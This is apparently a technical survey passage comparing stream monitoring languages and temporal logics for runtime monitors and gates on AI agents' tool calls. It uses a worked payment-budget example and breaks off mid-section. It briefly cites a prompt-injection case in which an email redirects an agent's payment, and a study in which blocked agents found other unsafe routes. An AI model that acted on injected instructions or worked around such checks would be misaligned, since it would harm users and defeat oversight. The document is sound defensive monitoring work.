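# Stream monitoring languages and temporal logics for quantitative rules on AI agents

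## Rules over an agent's tool calls and the monitors that check them

Stream monitoring languages and temporal logics are two families of notation for rules about what a running system may do. An engineer writes a rule in one of them, and a tool translates it into a monitor, a program that follows the system step by step and reports when the system breaks the rule. The study of these programs is called runtime verification. It is usually applied to software, hardware and sensor networks, and more recently to AI agents that pay bills, send messages and edit files for a user.

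Many of the rules people want for agents involve numbers, such as a limit on spending or on how often the agent may act. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety rules on agents, though with guarantees that so far cover only single steps or short stretches of a run. Such guarantees are not enough for a spending limit, which has to hold over the whole run.

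### Tool calls and traces

A tool-using agent is a language model that can have a surrounding program run functions for it. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* describes the loop. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, a structured message containing the name of a tool and values for its inputs, called arguments. The application runs the code and sends back the output, and the model returns text or more calls. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "harness" for the layer of ordinary software between each call and its execution. Every call passes through this layer, so there is always a place to put a check.

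The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to tools, fixes one format for these messages. A request to pay $120 to a payee A, written in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) with some required metadata left out, looks like this:

```json
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "pay",
              "arguments": { "payee": "A", "amount": 120 } } }
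```

We shorten this call to pay(A,120) from here on. Its name and arguments don't show what the agent paid earlier or when, so that information has to come from a record of the run.

An event is one recorded step of the run, such as a tool call with its name, arguments and time. A trace is the finite sequence of events seen so far. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, treats choosing what counts as an event as part of writing the rule, because a rule can only refer to what the trace contains. Fu and colleagues, for instance, record a call and its result as separate events. A model may request several calls in a single turn, so someone must also decide the order of events. The traces here list events one at a time, in a fixed order.

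A monitor needs a trace of the run because the last tool call alone can't always distinguish a harmless run from an attacked one. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give an example from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads. Two runs make the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, and send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account number the transaction lookup returned. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email.

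Existing records often lack the data needed for this kind of check. Kekatos and colleagues audited three collections of recorded agent runs, AgentDojo, STAC and R-Judge, and found that they record the order of the calls but no real timestamps. Order is enough to check a rule such as "approval before payment", but checking a rule about a ten-minute period requires timestamps. They propose recording twelve fields for every event, including a timestamp, the recipient, an approval identifier and a session identifier.

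The session identifier determines which calls count toward a limit such as "at most $500 a session". In July 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced a version of the standard without protocol-level sessions, in which each request is sent independently. Anyone who writes such a limit for an agent on that version has to define in the application which calls belong together.

### Monitors, verdicts and gates

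A monitor is a program, generated from a rule, that reads the trace event by event and reports whether the rule holds (the verdict). Kekatos and colleagues grant that a hand-written rule engine with some memory can do the same work, but they object that every application then encodes the policy afresh, in code that outsiders find hard to audit or reuse. Bartocci and colleagues add a security reason for generating monitors: people have to trust the monitor, and if a generator turns every rule into code in the same way, they can verify the generator instead of each monitor.

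If a rule requires a condition to hold always, one bad event violates it permanently, but no finite trace can confirm it permanently, because the run may continue and the next event may violate it. Until a violation occurs, a monitor can report only "no violation so far".

Some monitors read a finished log, while others run alongside the system. A gate is a monitor of the second kind that can block tool calls, holding each requested call until it has decided whether the call may run. Gates are easy to attach to current agents. GitHub documents a hook, a function that the harness runs before each tool call while the call waits. The hook receives a timestamp, the tool's name and its arguments, and returns "allow", "deny" or "ask", where "ask" passes the decision to the user. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes a similar hook for the coding agent Claude Code, and a separate one that runs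 only after a call has succeeded.

GitHub's sample policies are a list of forbidden tools and a list of permitted directories, and both can be checked using only the current call. The input that GitHub lists for the hook contains no earlier calls, so a gate that enforces a budget must store its own information about the run so far. Most of the design questions about monitors concern what to store.

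A gate also has less information than a monitor that reads a finished log, because it must decide from past events and the pending call alone, before the call's result or any later events exist. For example, a monitor with the complete log can check the rule "a receipt follows every payment within a day", but a gate cannot, even by delaying the payment, because the receipt comes only after the payment goes out. The rule's author can often rewrite such a rule so that it depends only on the past, as in "make no new payment while an older one has lacked its receipt for more than a day".

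Refusing a call does not end the run either. When Claude Code blocks a call, it shows the model the reason and continues, and the model may then try something else. Dantas and colleagues report a study of agents on customer-service tasks in which the checks blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the review rates the evidence for most of its main claims as very weak, but the result is still a reason to write rules over the whole trace rather than one call at a time.

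### "Always", "once" and "since"

Temporal logic starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each event. Let *payA* mean "this event is a payment to A" and *approveA* mean "this event is an approval of A". The ordinary connectives (and, or, not, implies) combine propositions at a single event. Temporal operators connect one event with others:

- **always** *p*: *p* is true at every event of the trace.
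- **once** *p*: *p* is true at this event or was true at an earlier one.
- *p* **since** *q*: *q* was true at some event up to now, and *p* has been true at every event after that one, the present event included.

"Once" and "since" are past-time operators. Two relatives come up now and then: "previous" looks exactly one event back, and "historically" requires that a proposition has been true at every event so far. With these pieces, an ordering rule fits on one line:

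```text
always (payA implies once approveA)
```

An implication fails only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The rule therefore fails only at a payment to A with no earlier approval of A.

"Since" becomes useful when the user can take an approval back. If the trace runs approve, revoke, pay, the rule above is content, because an approval did happen once. The stricter version catches the payment:

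```text
always (payA implies ((not revokeA) since approveA))
```

A gate can evaluate both operators without storing the trace. The value of each at event *i* depends only on event *i* and on the operator's own value one event earlier, which counts as false before the first event:

```text
(once p) at i     =  p at i   or   (once p) at i-1
(p since q) at i  =  q at i   or   (p at i  and  (p since q) at i-1)
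```

So one remembered bit per operator is enough, however long the run gets.

Researchers already apply this kind of logic to agents. Fu and colleagues' rule language includes all the past-time operators above. They use it to judge finished runs, not to stop calls. The judging is done with a model checker, a program that tests whether a formula holds of a formal model. Kekatos and colleagues write their approval rule for destructive actions as "always, for every *a*: *destructive(a)* implies once *approved(a)*". The quantifier "for every", which plain propositions lack, lets one rule cover every object.

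How well such rules work depends on which events the trace records. Kekatos and colleagues ran five of them, each for a different class of risky action, over recorded AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o. The rules fired on 70.1% of the successful attacks, but also on 29.3% of the harmless runs. None of the runs contained an approval event, so "once approved" was always false and each rule checked only whether an action was of a risky kind. As they admit, a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. Some other agent records do contain approvals. τ-bench is a benchmark of airline and retail service tasks whose policy tells the agent to ask first, and in 1,039 of its 1,980 recorded runs the user gave permission before the agent changed anything.

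### Streams and equations

A stream is a sequence of values over time. The amounts that an agent pays form an input stream, which the monitor receives. The running total is an output stream, which the monitor computes. A stream equation defines the current value of an output stream from current and earlier values of streams:

```text
total  =  (previous total, or 0 at the start)  +  amount
```

Here *amount* is zero at any event that is not a payment. Suppose the trace begins with an approval of A, a payment of 120 to A, an approval of B and a payment of 180 to B. The stream *total* then has the values 0, 120, 120, 300. Comparing *total* with a limit turns it into a rule. The comparison *total ≤ 500* is also a stream of truth values, and the monitor reports a violation when its value becomes false.

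Like the equation for "once", this equation computes the present value from the present event and the previous value, but it carries forward a number, *total*, instead of a single bit. According to Bartocci and colleagues, the strength of stream languages is that they make it straightforward to compute values over a trace as well as verdicts. These computations can also use references to earlier values and windows of time. Temporal logics can express sums with aggregation operators.

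### Four rules and one payment trace

A small example can carry the comparison. An agent pays invoices under four rules:

1. Pay only approved payees.
2. Pay at most $500 a session.
3. Pay at most $200 to any one payee.
4. Make at most three payments in any ten minutes.

These are ordinary rules. The Model Context Protocol, for example, already requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls and advises clients to log them for audit. Rules 2 and 3 both count within one session, and the following trace covers a single session. In this example the monitor only observes, and every payment goes through. A gate would have blocked some of these payments, which would have changed the later sums.

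| Minute | Event | Session total | Total for this payee | Payments in the last ten minutes | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | 120 | 120 | 1 | – |
| 3 | approve(B) | 120 | – | 1 | – |
| 4 | pay(B,180) | 300 | 180 | 2 | – |
| 6 | pay(A,90) | 390 | 210 | 3 | payee cap |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | 450 | 60 | 4 | approval, rate limit |
| 19 | approve(D) | 450 | – | 0 | – |
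| 20 | pay(D,200) | 650 | 200 | 1 | session budget |

The first violation comes at minute 6, when the two payments to A, though each is small, total $210, which is $10 over the cap. The payment at minute 8 breaks two rules because nobody has approved C and it is the fourth payment within ten minutes, after those at minutes 1, 4 and 6. The next payment, $200 to D at minute 20, breaks the session budget by taking the total from $450 to $650. It breaks no other rule, since the earlier payments have dropped out of the ten-minute count, D is approved, and $200 is exactly what the cap allows for one payee.

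The rules require different kinds of computation. For the approval rule, the monitor checks that the payee in each payment matches the payee in an earlier approval, without knowing in advance which names will appear. This takes no arithmetic. For the session budget and the rate limit, the monitor computes a number and compares it with a limit, regardless of who receives the money. The payee cap combines both tasks, because the monitor must keep a separate sum for each payee that appears.

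The dispute is whether stream equations suit such rules better than temporal logic formulas do. If they do, a further question is what rule writers lose by using them.

There are three views on how to write quantitative rules on tool calls: as stream equations, in a temporal logic with quantifiers and aggregation, or with both. Kekatos and colleagues touch on this choice when they explain why they chose MonPoly, a monitor for temporal logic. They say the stream tools TeSSLa and RTLola are strong at numeric computation but weaker at matching values across events when the values, such as payee names, can be arbitrary strings. For the payment rules, that would favour equations for the budget and the rate limit, logic for the approval rule, and neither clearly for the payee cap.

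## The case for stream equations: Lola, RTLola and TeSSLa

The designers of stream languages claim more than the advantage in arithmetic that Kekatos and colleagues concede. In their view, a program that monitors a temporal formula already computes equations whose values are true or false. Writing the equations directly therefore keeps the past-time operators and also allows numerical values.

César Sánchez, one of the designers of Lola, the first of these languages, makes the argument most fully in *Online and Offline Stream Runtime Verification of Synchronous Systems* (2018). He starts from the algorithms that monitor temporal logic, which combine each new event with a remembered value. That value doesn't have to be a truth value, and with another data type the same procedure computes statistics. Sánchez concludes that a language should separate which earlier or later values an equation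 refers to from what the equation does with them.

### From "once" to a counter

The step-by-step rules for "once" and "since" become Lola equations almost unchanged. An offset refers to a stream's value a fixed number of steps away, with a default where no such step exists. For example, `s[-1, d]` is the value of *s* one event earlier, or *d* if there is no earlier event.

```text
once_p     :=  p or once_p[-1, false]
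p_since_q  :=  q or (p and p_since_q[-1, false])
```

"Historically" has the same shape as "once", with "and" for "or" and a default of true. Now replace "or" with "+" in the first equation, replace the default false with 0, and let *p* contribute 1 when it is true:

```text
count_p    :=  (if p then 1 else 0) + count_p[-1, 0]
```

The reference in time is the same as before, exactly one event back. With the maximum in place of the sum, the equation computes the largest payment so far:

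```text
largest    :=  max(amount, largest[-1, 0])
```

On the payment trace, with *p* standing for "this event is a payment" and *amount* zero at approvals, the three streams run like this:

| Minute | Event | once_p | count_p | largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | false | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | true | 1 | 120 |
| 3 | approve(B) | true | 1 | 120 |
| 4 | pay(B,180) | true | 2 | 180 |
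| 6 | pay(A,90) | true | 3 | 180 |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | true | 4 | 180 |
| 19 | approve(D) | true | 4 | 180 |
| 20 | pay(D,200) | true | 5 | 200 |

Writing a recursive equation for every use of "once" would be tedious. In *HLola*, Gorostiaga and Sánchez avoid this by embedding Lola in Haskell, a functional programming language, which lets users package equations as reusable definitions. Their library of past-time operators defines "historically", "once" and "since" in one equation each, so a user who imports it can write `once p` without seeing the recursion. The same library defines a counter of the events at which a proposition was false and a stream for the percentage of such events.

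When Sánchez's argument is extended from truth values to richer data, storing one value per stream limits the memory only if the values have a fixed size. A truth value always fits in one bit, but the memory needed for an integer can grow slowly, and a queue, which Sánchez also allows as a data type, can grow with the run.

Numbers also help with rules that no finite trace can break. In *LOLA*, the paper that introduced the language, D'Angelo, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2005) give the example "there are only finitely many retransmissions of each package". Every finite trace satisfies this rule, so a monitor can never report a violation. They would rather compute the average number of retransmissions. For an agent, "it eventually stops retrying" has the same defect, but a rule can compare the number of retries with a limit.

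Integer streams go beyond what Boolean streams can express, too. D’Angelo and colleagues show this with a rule that one kind of event must never fall behind another in number. In the payment example this could be "never more payments than approvals":

```text
balance    :=  balance[-1, 0] + (if approve then 1 else 0)
                              - (if pay then 1 else 0)
trigger balance < 0
```

The balance over the eight events is 1, 0, 1, 0, -1, -2, -1, -2, so the rule first fails at minute 6. The paper's own version of this example has an off-by-one error, which full arithmetic makes possible. Its last line uses "≤ 0", which doesn't match the rule as worded because it also fires when the two numbers are equal. Here it would raise an alarm at minute 1, after one approval and one payment.

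### Between temporal logics and programming languages

Torfah (2019), in *Stream-based Monitors for Real-time Properties*, places stream languages between temporal logics and programming languages. With a temporal logic, a tool can build the monitor from the formula automatically, guarantee that the monitor does what the formula requires, and bound the memory it will use, but the verdict is only true or false. An engineer who writes the gate in a programming language such as Python can make it compute anything, but loses those guarantees. Stream languages have arithmetic and rich data types, and a tool can still analyse a set of equations before use because every reference in time is explicit.

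Torfah's picture is a fair account of why these languages exist, but its left end is too narrow for the present question. Sánchez (2021), in *Synchronous and Asynchronous Stream Runtime Verification*, also calls stream languages more expressive than temporal logics because the logics have only Boolean observations and verdicts. That is true of the basic propositional logic behind "once" and "since". But MonPoly's logic has variables for data and operators for sums, so it belongs somewhat to the right of where Torfah puts temporal logic.

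A gate doesn't need a detailed verdict either, since it can only allow, deny or ask. The numbers matter for reaching that decision, and perhaps for explaining it, since "$10 over the cap for payee A" is more useful to the user than "denied".

The guarantees in the middle of the spectrum also have conditions. Torfah acknowledges that a tool can't in general compute a memory bound for a window over inputs that arrive at an unknown rate, because any number of events may fall inside the window.

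### Lola: equations with exactly one solution

A Lola specification lists typed input streams and gives one equation for each output stream. The right-hand side of an equation may contain only constants, stream names, functions such as "+" or "and", if-then-else, and offsets. Only offsets refer to other moments, and they may point forward or back. For example, `s[2, false]` is the value of *s* two events later, or false if the trace ends first. A user can mark a Boolean expression as a trigger, and the monitor then sends a notification whenever the expression is true.

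These equations look like assignments in a program but work differently. D’Angelo and colleagues treat a specification as a system of simultaneous equations, one for every output stream at every position in the trace. Their order on the page is irrelevant. A specification is useful as a monitor if, for every possible input, exactly one set of output streams solves the system. They call such a specification well-defined. Both of the following fail, each on its own:

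```text
ok  :=  ok and (amount <= 200)
ok  :=  not ok
```

For a payment of 120, the first equation reduces to "ok equals ok". Both true and false solve it, so a gate built on it would have no basis for a decision. The second equation has no solution.

A tool cannot always detect this by reasoning about the values. Sánchez points out that for rich data types, it is undecidable whether a specification is well-defined, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. Lola therefore checks a stricter condition that depends only on how the equations refer to each other. The check uses a dependency graph with one node per stream. If the equation for *x* contains `y[k, d]`, the graph has an arrow from *x* to *y* with weight *k*, and a plain mention of *y* gives an arrow with weight 0. A specification is well-formed if no route along the arrows from a stream back to itself has weights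 that add up to zero.

A zero total means that a value depends on itself at the same moment. In `ok := not ok` the loop is visible at a glance. It is easier to miss when it passes through two streams:

```text
x  :=  y[1, 0]
y  :=  x[-1, 0]
```

Here *x* at event 5 depends on *y* at event 6, which depends on *x* at event 5. The route may also pass through the same stream more than once. An equation for `s` that refers to both `s[-1, 0]` and `s[1, 0]` has one loop of weight -1 and another of weight +1. Following both loops gives a total weight of zero, and each value would depend on its neighbour, which depends on it. The payment counter has a single loop of weight -1, which is harmless because the monitor has already computed the previous value.

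D'Angelo and colleagues prove that every well-formed specification is well-defined. The converse does not hold. For example, Lola rejects the equation `s := s and not s` even though it has exactly one solution, false everywhere. In practice, specification authors don't need equations like this.

### One step of the monitor, and the price of looking ahead

The algorithm of D’Angelo and colleagues keeps two stores. One holds resolved equations, in which a stream at some position equals a known value, and the other holds equations that still contain unknowns. Suppose that a monitor for `count_p` has processed four events of the payment trace and that pay(A,90) now arrives as the fifth:

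1. The monitor records the input: *p* is true at event 5.
2. It adds the counter's equation for this position, count(5) = (if p(5) then 1 else 0) + count(4).
3. It substitutes the values it has and simplifies. Since count(4) is 2, the equation becomes count(5) = 3 and moves to the resolved store. If the equation belonged to a trigger and had come out true, the monitor would report a violation.
4. It discards count(4), because no later equation refers that far back.

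When there are several output streams, the monitor uses the dependency graph to decide the order in which to evaluate them. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the monitor can ignore references to past values when choosing this order, since those values are already available, and then evaluate each stream after the streams whose present values it needs.

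Forward offsets are the reason for the second store. The rule "a receipt follows every payment" needs one:

```text
receipt_later  :=  receipt or receipt_later[1, false]
trigger pay and not receipt_later
```

Suppose a trace consists of a payment, two lookups and a receipt, in that order. At the payment, no receipt has arrived, so the equation simplifies to receipt_later(1) = receipt_later(2), which the monitor can't resolve yet. Each lookup adds another equation of the same kind. When the receipt arrives at the fourth event, receipt_later(4) becomes true and all the pending equations resolve at once. If no receipt arrives, they stay in memory until the trace ends, when the default resolves them to false. The specification is well-formed because its loop has weight +1, not 0, but the monitor may not reach a verdict until the end of the run.

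The same requirement has a version that only looks back. D’Angelo and colleagues rewrite a rule about requests and grants in this way, and for payments their version becomes:

```text
waiting  :=  not receipt and (pay or waiting[-1, false])
trigger ended and waiting
```

The monitor now resolves `waiting` at every event and stores a single bit. The stream `ended` is true only at the last event. Both versions accept any receipt, including one for a different payment. Torfah remarks that monitors with forward offsets can generally be rewritten with backward ones, and that forward offsets mainly serve to encode temporal formulas such as "until".

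A fixed forward offset delays the verdict by a limited number of events. If a rule requires the receipt within two events of the payment, the verdict comes at most two events after the payment. That is soon enough for a monitor that only reports, but not for a gate, which must allow or block the payment before any later event occurs.

Older languages for building synchronous systems, such as Lustre and Esterel, forbid references to the future because a running system can't compute an output from inputs it hasn't received. D'Angelo and colleagues allowed them in Lola because a specification describes behaviour rather than producing it. A gate on tool calls does both, so its equations can't refer to the future.

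### RTLola: events at different times

In Lola, every input stream receives a value at every step, which suits a circuit with a clock. *Real-time Stream-based Monitoring* (Faymonville, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2017) objects that much data does not arrive synchronously. In its example of an online shop, new reviews of a product may come seconds or years apart. Running every stream at the rate of the fastest would waste memory and time. The paper's extension, RTLola, accepts inputs at unknown rates, provided that each event has a timestamp and events arrive in order.

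With that change, an equation no longer determines when the monitor should compute it, so an output stream in RTLola is either event-based or periodic. An event-based stream has an activation condition after the sign `@`, which names the inputs whose arrival causes a new value. A periodic stream has a rate, such as `@1Hz` for once a second.

The balance of approvals and payments shows the event-based kind in the tutorial's syntax. Approvals and payments are now separate inputs:

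```text
input approve: String
input pay: Int
output approvals @approve := approvals.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + 1
output payments  @pay     := payments.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + 1
output balance @(approve || pay) := approvals.hold(or: 0) - payments.hold(or: 0)
trigger balance < 0 "More payments than approvals"
```

The `hold` in the fifth line fetches a stream's latest value, however old, and the rule can fail without it. If someone writes `output balance := approvals - payments`, with no `hold` and no activation condition, RTLola infers that `balance` gets a value only when both inputs receive one at the same moment. Baumeister and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a drone and a nearby aircraft that report their positions independently. The distance between them doesn't update unless the two reports coincide. In a trace that lists events one at a time, an approval and a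 payment never coincide, so `balance` would never have a value and the trigger would never fire, just as if the agent were obeying the spending rule.

Periodic streams exist for what event-based ones miss. As Baumeister and colleagues put it, a monitor that reacts only to events cannot detect a frozen system, because it freezes too. Torfah gives a check on a satellite-navigation sensor that should deliver at least five readings a second:

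```text
input gps: (Float64, Float64)
output gps_glitch @1Hz := gps.aggregate(over: 2s, using: count)
trigger gps_glitch < 10 "GPS sensor: frequency < 5Hz"
```

Once a second, the monitor counts the readings from the last two seconds and raises an alarm if there are fewer than ten. The `aggregate` expression defines a sliding window in RTLola. `over` sets the window's length, and `using` sets the function applied to the readings in it, such as a count, a sum, an average or a maximum.

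When a monitor should compute a window depends on the type of rule. An "at most" rule, such as the limit of three payments in ten minutes, can only be violated when a payment arrives, so the monitor only needs to compute the window at each payment. An "at least" rule, like the one for the sensor, is violated while no events are arriving, so a monitor that computes the window only on arrivals will detect the violation late or miss it.

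Periodic evaluation also reduces the memory needed for windows. For a five-second window computed every second, the monitor keeps five partial counts, one per second, and at each step drops the oldest and adds the newest, so it doesn't have to store individual events. Torfah notes that this works for counts, sums and maxima but not for the median. Periodic evaluation is a drawback for a gate, though, because a gate needs the count at the moment of the call and cannot wait for the next tick.

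Windows repeat, over stretches of real time, the exchange of "or" for "+". The tutorial's drone monitor warns of a collision only if the other aircraft has been coming closer for five seconds without interruption:

```text
closer.aggregate(over_exactly: 5s, using: forall).defaults(to: false)
```

This is the temporal operator "historically" with a time bound, written with the same construct used elsewhere to compute counts. `forall` joins the values in the window with "and", just as `count` adds them up.

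Other temporal formulas are harder to write as stream equations. Torfah encodes signal temporal logic, a logic for continuously changing measurements, in RTLola. One of the logic's operators requires a condition to hold until another becomes true within a given interval. This operator is a single symbol with two time bounds in the logic, but its RTLola encoding takes about fifteen lines, with nested conditions and a parameterized stream that keeps a separate copy of the equation for each starting time. So the equations can express the logic, as their advocates claim, but an author who needs that operator often would do better with the formula or a library.

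### TeSSLa: a few operators and recursion

TeSSLa takes a more austere approach to timed events. *TeSSLa* (2018), by Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues, builds the language on a small core, to which authors add their own definitions. Every event has a timestamp, and streams need not have events at the same times. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (2019) lists six core operators. Two of them are constants: `nil`, the stream with no events, and `unit`, the stream with a single event at time zero. The other four do the work:

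- **time**(*s*) has an event wherever *s* has one, and its value is the timestamp.
- **lift**(*f*) turns an ordinary function *f* on values into a function on streams, applied timestamp by timestamp. The function can also handle the case in which one of the streams has no event at that time.
- **last**(*v*, *r*) has an event at each event of *r*, carrying the most recent earlier value of *v*.
- **delay**(*d*, *r*) is a timer. Values on *d* set how long it runs, events on *r* reset it, and it produces an event when the time is up.

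Familiar operations are built from these operators. `merge` is a lifted function that joins two streams, using the first stream's event when both have one at the same time. `last` and `lift` together do what `hold` does in RTLola. For example, to subtract one count from another whenever either changes, the monitor combines the new value of one with the last known value of the other.

A stream can also refer to itself safely through `last`. Because `last` returns only strictly earlier values, the monitor can still compute the unique solution event by event. TeSSLa has no forward references, so it avoids Lola's pending equations.

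`delay` is the one operator that creates events at times when no input arrived. Suppose that a program should write to a buffer at least every five time units. With `time` and `last`, a monitor can compute the gap between two writes, but it discovers a gap that is too long only when the late write finally comes. The following stream has an event as soon as the five units are over, where `const(5)(write)` turns every write into the timeout value 5:

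```text
error  :=  delay(const(5)(write), write)
```

A periodic RTLola stream would detect the same silence only at its next tick. Sánchez compares synchronous languages like Lola with event-based ones and shows how each can simulate the other under certain conditions. If outputs occur only when inputs do, Lola can simulate an event-based language efficiently by filling the gaps with "empty" values, and periodic timeouts can be added. But Sánchez knows of no translation into a synchronous language when the monitor computes the times of new events during the run, as `delay` allows.

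TeSSLa has no built-in sliding window, which Torfah counts against it. TeSSLa's designers see this as an advantage, because recursion lets users define their own aggregations instead of depending on a fixed list. RTLola can express a count over ten minutes in one line. In TeSSLa, the user would have to define how expired events leave the count, for instance with a stream whose value is a list of recent timestamps.

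### One counter in three languages

The equation that counts payments so far is short enough to show side by side in all three languages. In Lola, *pay* is true or false at every event, while in RTLola and TeSSLa it is a stream with events only at payments.

```text
Lola      payments = payments[-1, 0] + ite(pay, 1, 0)

RTLola    output payments @pay := payments.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: 0) + 1

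TeSSLa    payments := merge(last(payments, pay) + 1, 0)
```

Lola's `ite` is its if-then-else. It has to be there because the equation also applies at approvals, where it adds 0. RTLola replaces it with the activation condition `@pay`. In TeSSLa, the second argument of `last` determines the timing, and the merged 0, a single event at time zero, provides the starting value. The payment trace gives three different streams:

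| Minute | Event | Lola | RTLola | TeSSLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | approve(B) | 1 | – | – |
| 4 | pay(B,180) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | pay(A,90) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 19 | approve(D) | 4 | – | – |
| 20 | pay(D,200) | 5 | 5 | 5 |

TeSSLa's value at minute 0 comes from the starting event, not the approval. If the trace had begun with a payment timestamped exactly zero, `last` would have had no earlier value to return, and this equation would not have counted the payment.

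Lola's simple model is enough for many agent rules. A gate decides only when a call arrives, so its outputs occur only when its inputs do, and Sánchez finds that a synchronous language loses nothing in that case. The extra features of RTLola and TeSSLa are useful for limits over clock time, because an offset of -3 in Lola reaches back three events regardless of how much time they span. They are also useful for rules about things that fail to happen.

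### Where engineers have used these languages

Lola began in chip design. D'Angelo and colleagues tested it on two sets of assertions from Synopsys, a company that makes chip-design software, which they translated into Lola by hand. The specification for a memory controller had 13 input streams and 15 triggers, and the one for a PCI bus, a standard connection between computer components, had 15 input streams and 87 triggers. On a trace of a million simulation steps, the memory controller monitor took about 34 seconds and the PCI monitor about 468, on 2005 hardware. Even the slower monitor handled about 2,000 steps a second, far more than an agent that makes a tool call every few seconds needs. The test is weaker evidence that the equations find mistakes, because the researchers planted the bugs in the PCI circuit themselves and report "numerous useful trigger violations" without saying how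 many of the bugs these revealed.

RTLola is used mainly in aviation. Baumeister and colleagues cite the German Aerospace Center's unmanned research aircraft and Volocopter's electric aircraft as examples. The tool can interpret a specification directly or compile it to software or a hardware circuit. Gorostiaga and Sánchez used HLola on missions to check that each drone stayed out of forbidden zones and was level and near its target when it took a picture.

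TeSSLa is meant for monitoring processors from outside. Many processors have a built-in tracing unit that outputs a compressed record of the instructions they execute. Special hardware can decode this record and evaluate TeSSLa equations on it at up to 100 million events a second, while the monitored program runs unmodified. One published example checks that a car's software reads the brake sensors within four milliseconds of activating the brakes.

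These accounts come almost entirely from the languages' designers and their partners. Torfah bases his claim that practitioners have received stream languages well on his group's own experience, and he cites no comparison with engineers who used something else.

Work on the languages continues. *Stream-Based Monitoring with RTLola* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the current software, and *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and Kohn, 2026) addresses errors that might occur in the monitor itself while it runs. The *Program* for Runtime Verification 2026, the field's annual conference, lists four talks on stream monitoring in a single morning, after an opening talk by Torfah on AI-based autonomy. They cover uncertain data, monitors that engineers can reconfigure, the generation of monitors from domain knowledge, and access to external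 data.

None of these applications is a guardrail for a tool-calling AI agent. Only two of the agent studies in the previous section, by Kekatos and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues, wrote their rules in a formal language, and both used temporal logic. Someone may have built a stream-based agent gate, but the published work described here doesn't include a test of one. The case for using stream equations on agents is therefore based on experience with circuits, aircraft and processors.

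Only some of that experience carries over to AI agents. The arithmetic is the same for dollars as for metres. But a drone's sensors deliver mostly numbers on a few known channels, while tool calls are full of names, addresses and text, and much of what a rule needs may lie outside the trace. For example, a company's list of approved payees is likely to be in an accounting database. In *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries*, Finkbeiner, Scheerer and colleagues acknowledge that existing stream monitors handle large external data sources poorly, and they add queries to databases and online services. The monitor must then deal with late answers. This is easier for a gate than for a monitor on an aircraft in flight, because the gate can hold the payment until the database replies.

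## The case for temporal logic: quantifiers and aggregation over the past

Supporters of temporal logic can accept Sánchez's account of how a monitor works, but they object to making rule writers specify those workings. "Pay only approved payees" is a condition on the trace. It doesn't specify how the monitor stores the approved names or when it may drop one. In a stream language, the rule writer has to settle part of this by defining a stream that carries the names from one event to the next. In a temporal logic with variables, the rule writer states only the condition, and one general engine maintains the stored state for every rule.

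Kekatos and colleagues argue that developers should write policies for agents as temporal logic formulas rather than in application-specific code. A formula's meaning doesn't depend on the program that evaluates it, so developers can replace that program without changing the policy.

Researchers gave four monitors (MonPoly, VeriMon, DejaVu and their own checker) the rule "no risky action without an earlier approval" and the same log from STAC, a collection of 483 recorded attacks. All four reported the same 347 violations. Guard code for a single application can't be cross-checked this way, because the code is the only definition of the policy.

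### Predicates, quantifiers and time bounds

The logic behind MonPoly is MFOTL, metric first-order temporal logic. "First-order" means that formulas have variables that range over data values, and "metric" means that temporal operators can have time bounds. MFOTL treats an event as a set of facts, each with a predicate name and values, such as pay(A,120). An author builds formulas from these pieces:

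```text
pay(p, a)                                   predicate with variables or constants
p = q,   a > 200                            comparison
not F,   F and G,   F or G,   F implies G
exists x. F,   for all x. F                 quantifiers
previous[l,u] F,   once[l,u] F,   F since[l,u] G
```

A formula with variables is true or false only relative to an assignment, which gives each variable one value. For a fixed assignment, and with t(i) for the time of event *i*, the main definitions are:

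```text
pay(p,a) at i        event i contains the fact pay(p,a), with the
                     assigned values in place of p and a
(exists x. F) at i   F holds at i for at least one value of x
(once[l,u] F) at i   F holds at some event j up to i,
                     and t(i) - t(j) lies between l and u
(F since[l,u] G) at i
                     G holds at some event j up to i,
                     t(i) - t(j) lies between l and u,
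                     and F holds at every event after j, up to and including i
```

Without the bounds, "once" and "since" are the same operators as before. MFOTL also has operators for future events, but a gate doesn't need them.

The approval rule now fits on one line and covers every payee, including names that nobody knew when the author wrote the rule:

```text
always, for all p and a:   pay(p,a) implies once approve(p)
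```

The variable *p* appears on both sides, which ties each payment to an approval of the same payee.

For time bounds, Kekatos and colleagues give the example of an agent that may export data only if the user consented within the last 24 hours. In MonPoly's notation, a violation is:

```text
export(o) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] consent(o))
```

Their log has a consent at hour 0, exports at hours 12 and 48, a new consent at hour 50 and an export at hour 60. MonPoly reports only the export at hour 48. They wrote the log themselves because the recorded agent runs have no timestamps, so it shows how the operator works but not how often agents break such rules.

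### The approval rule on the payment trace

To find violations, a monitor looks for values that make the rule false. Those are the values that satisfy this formula:

```text
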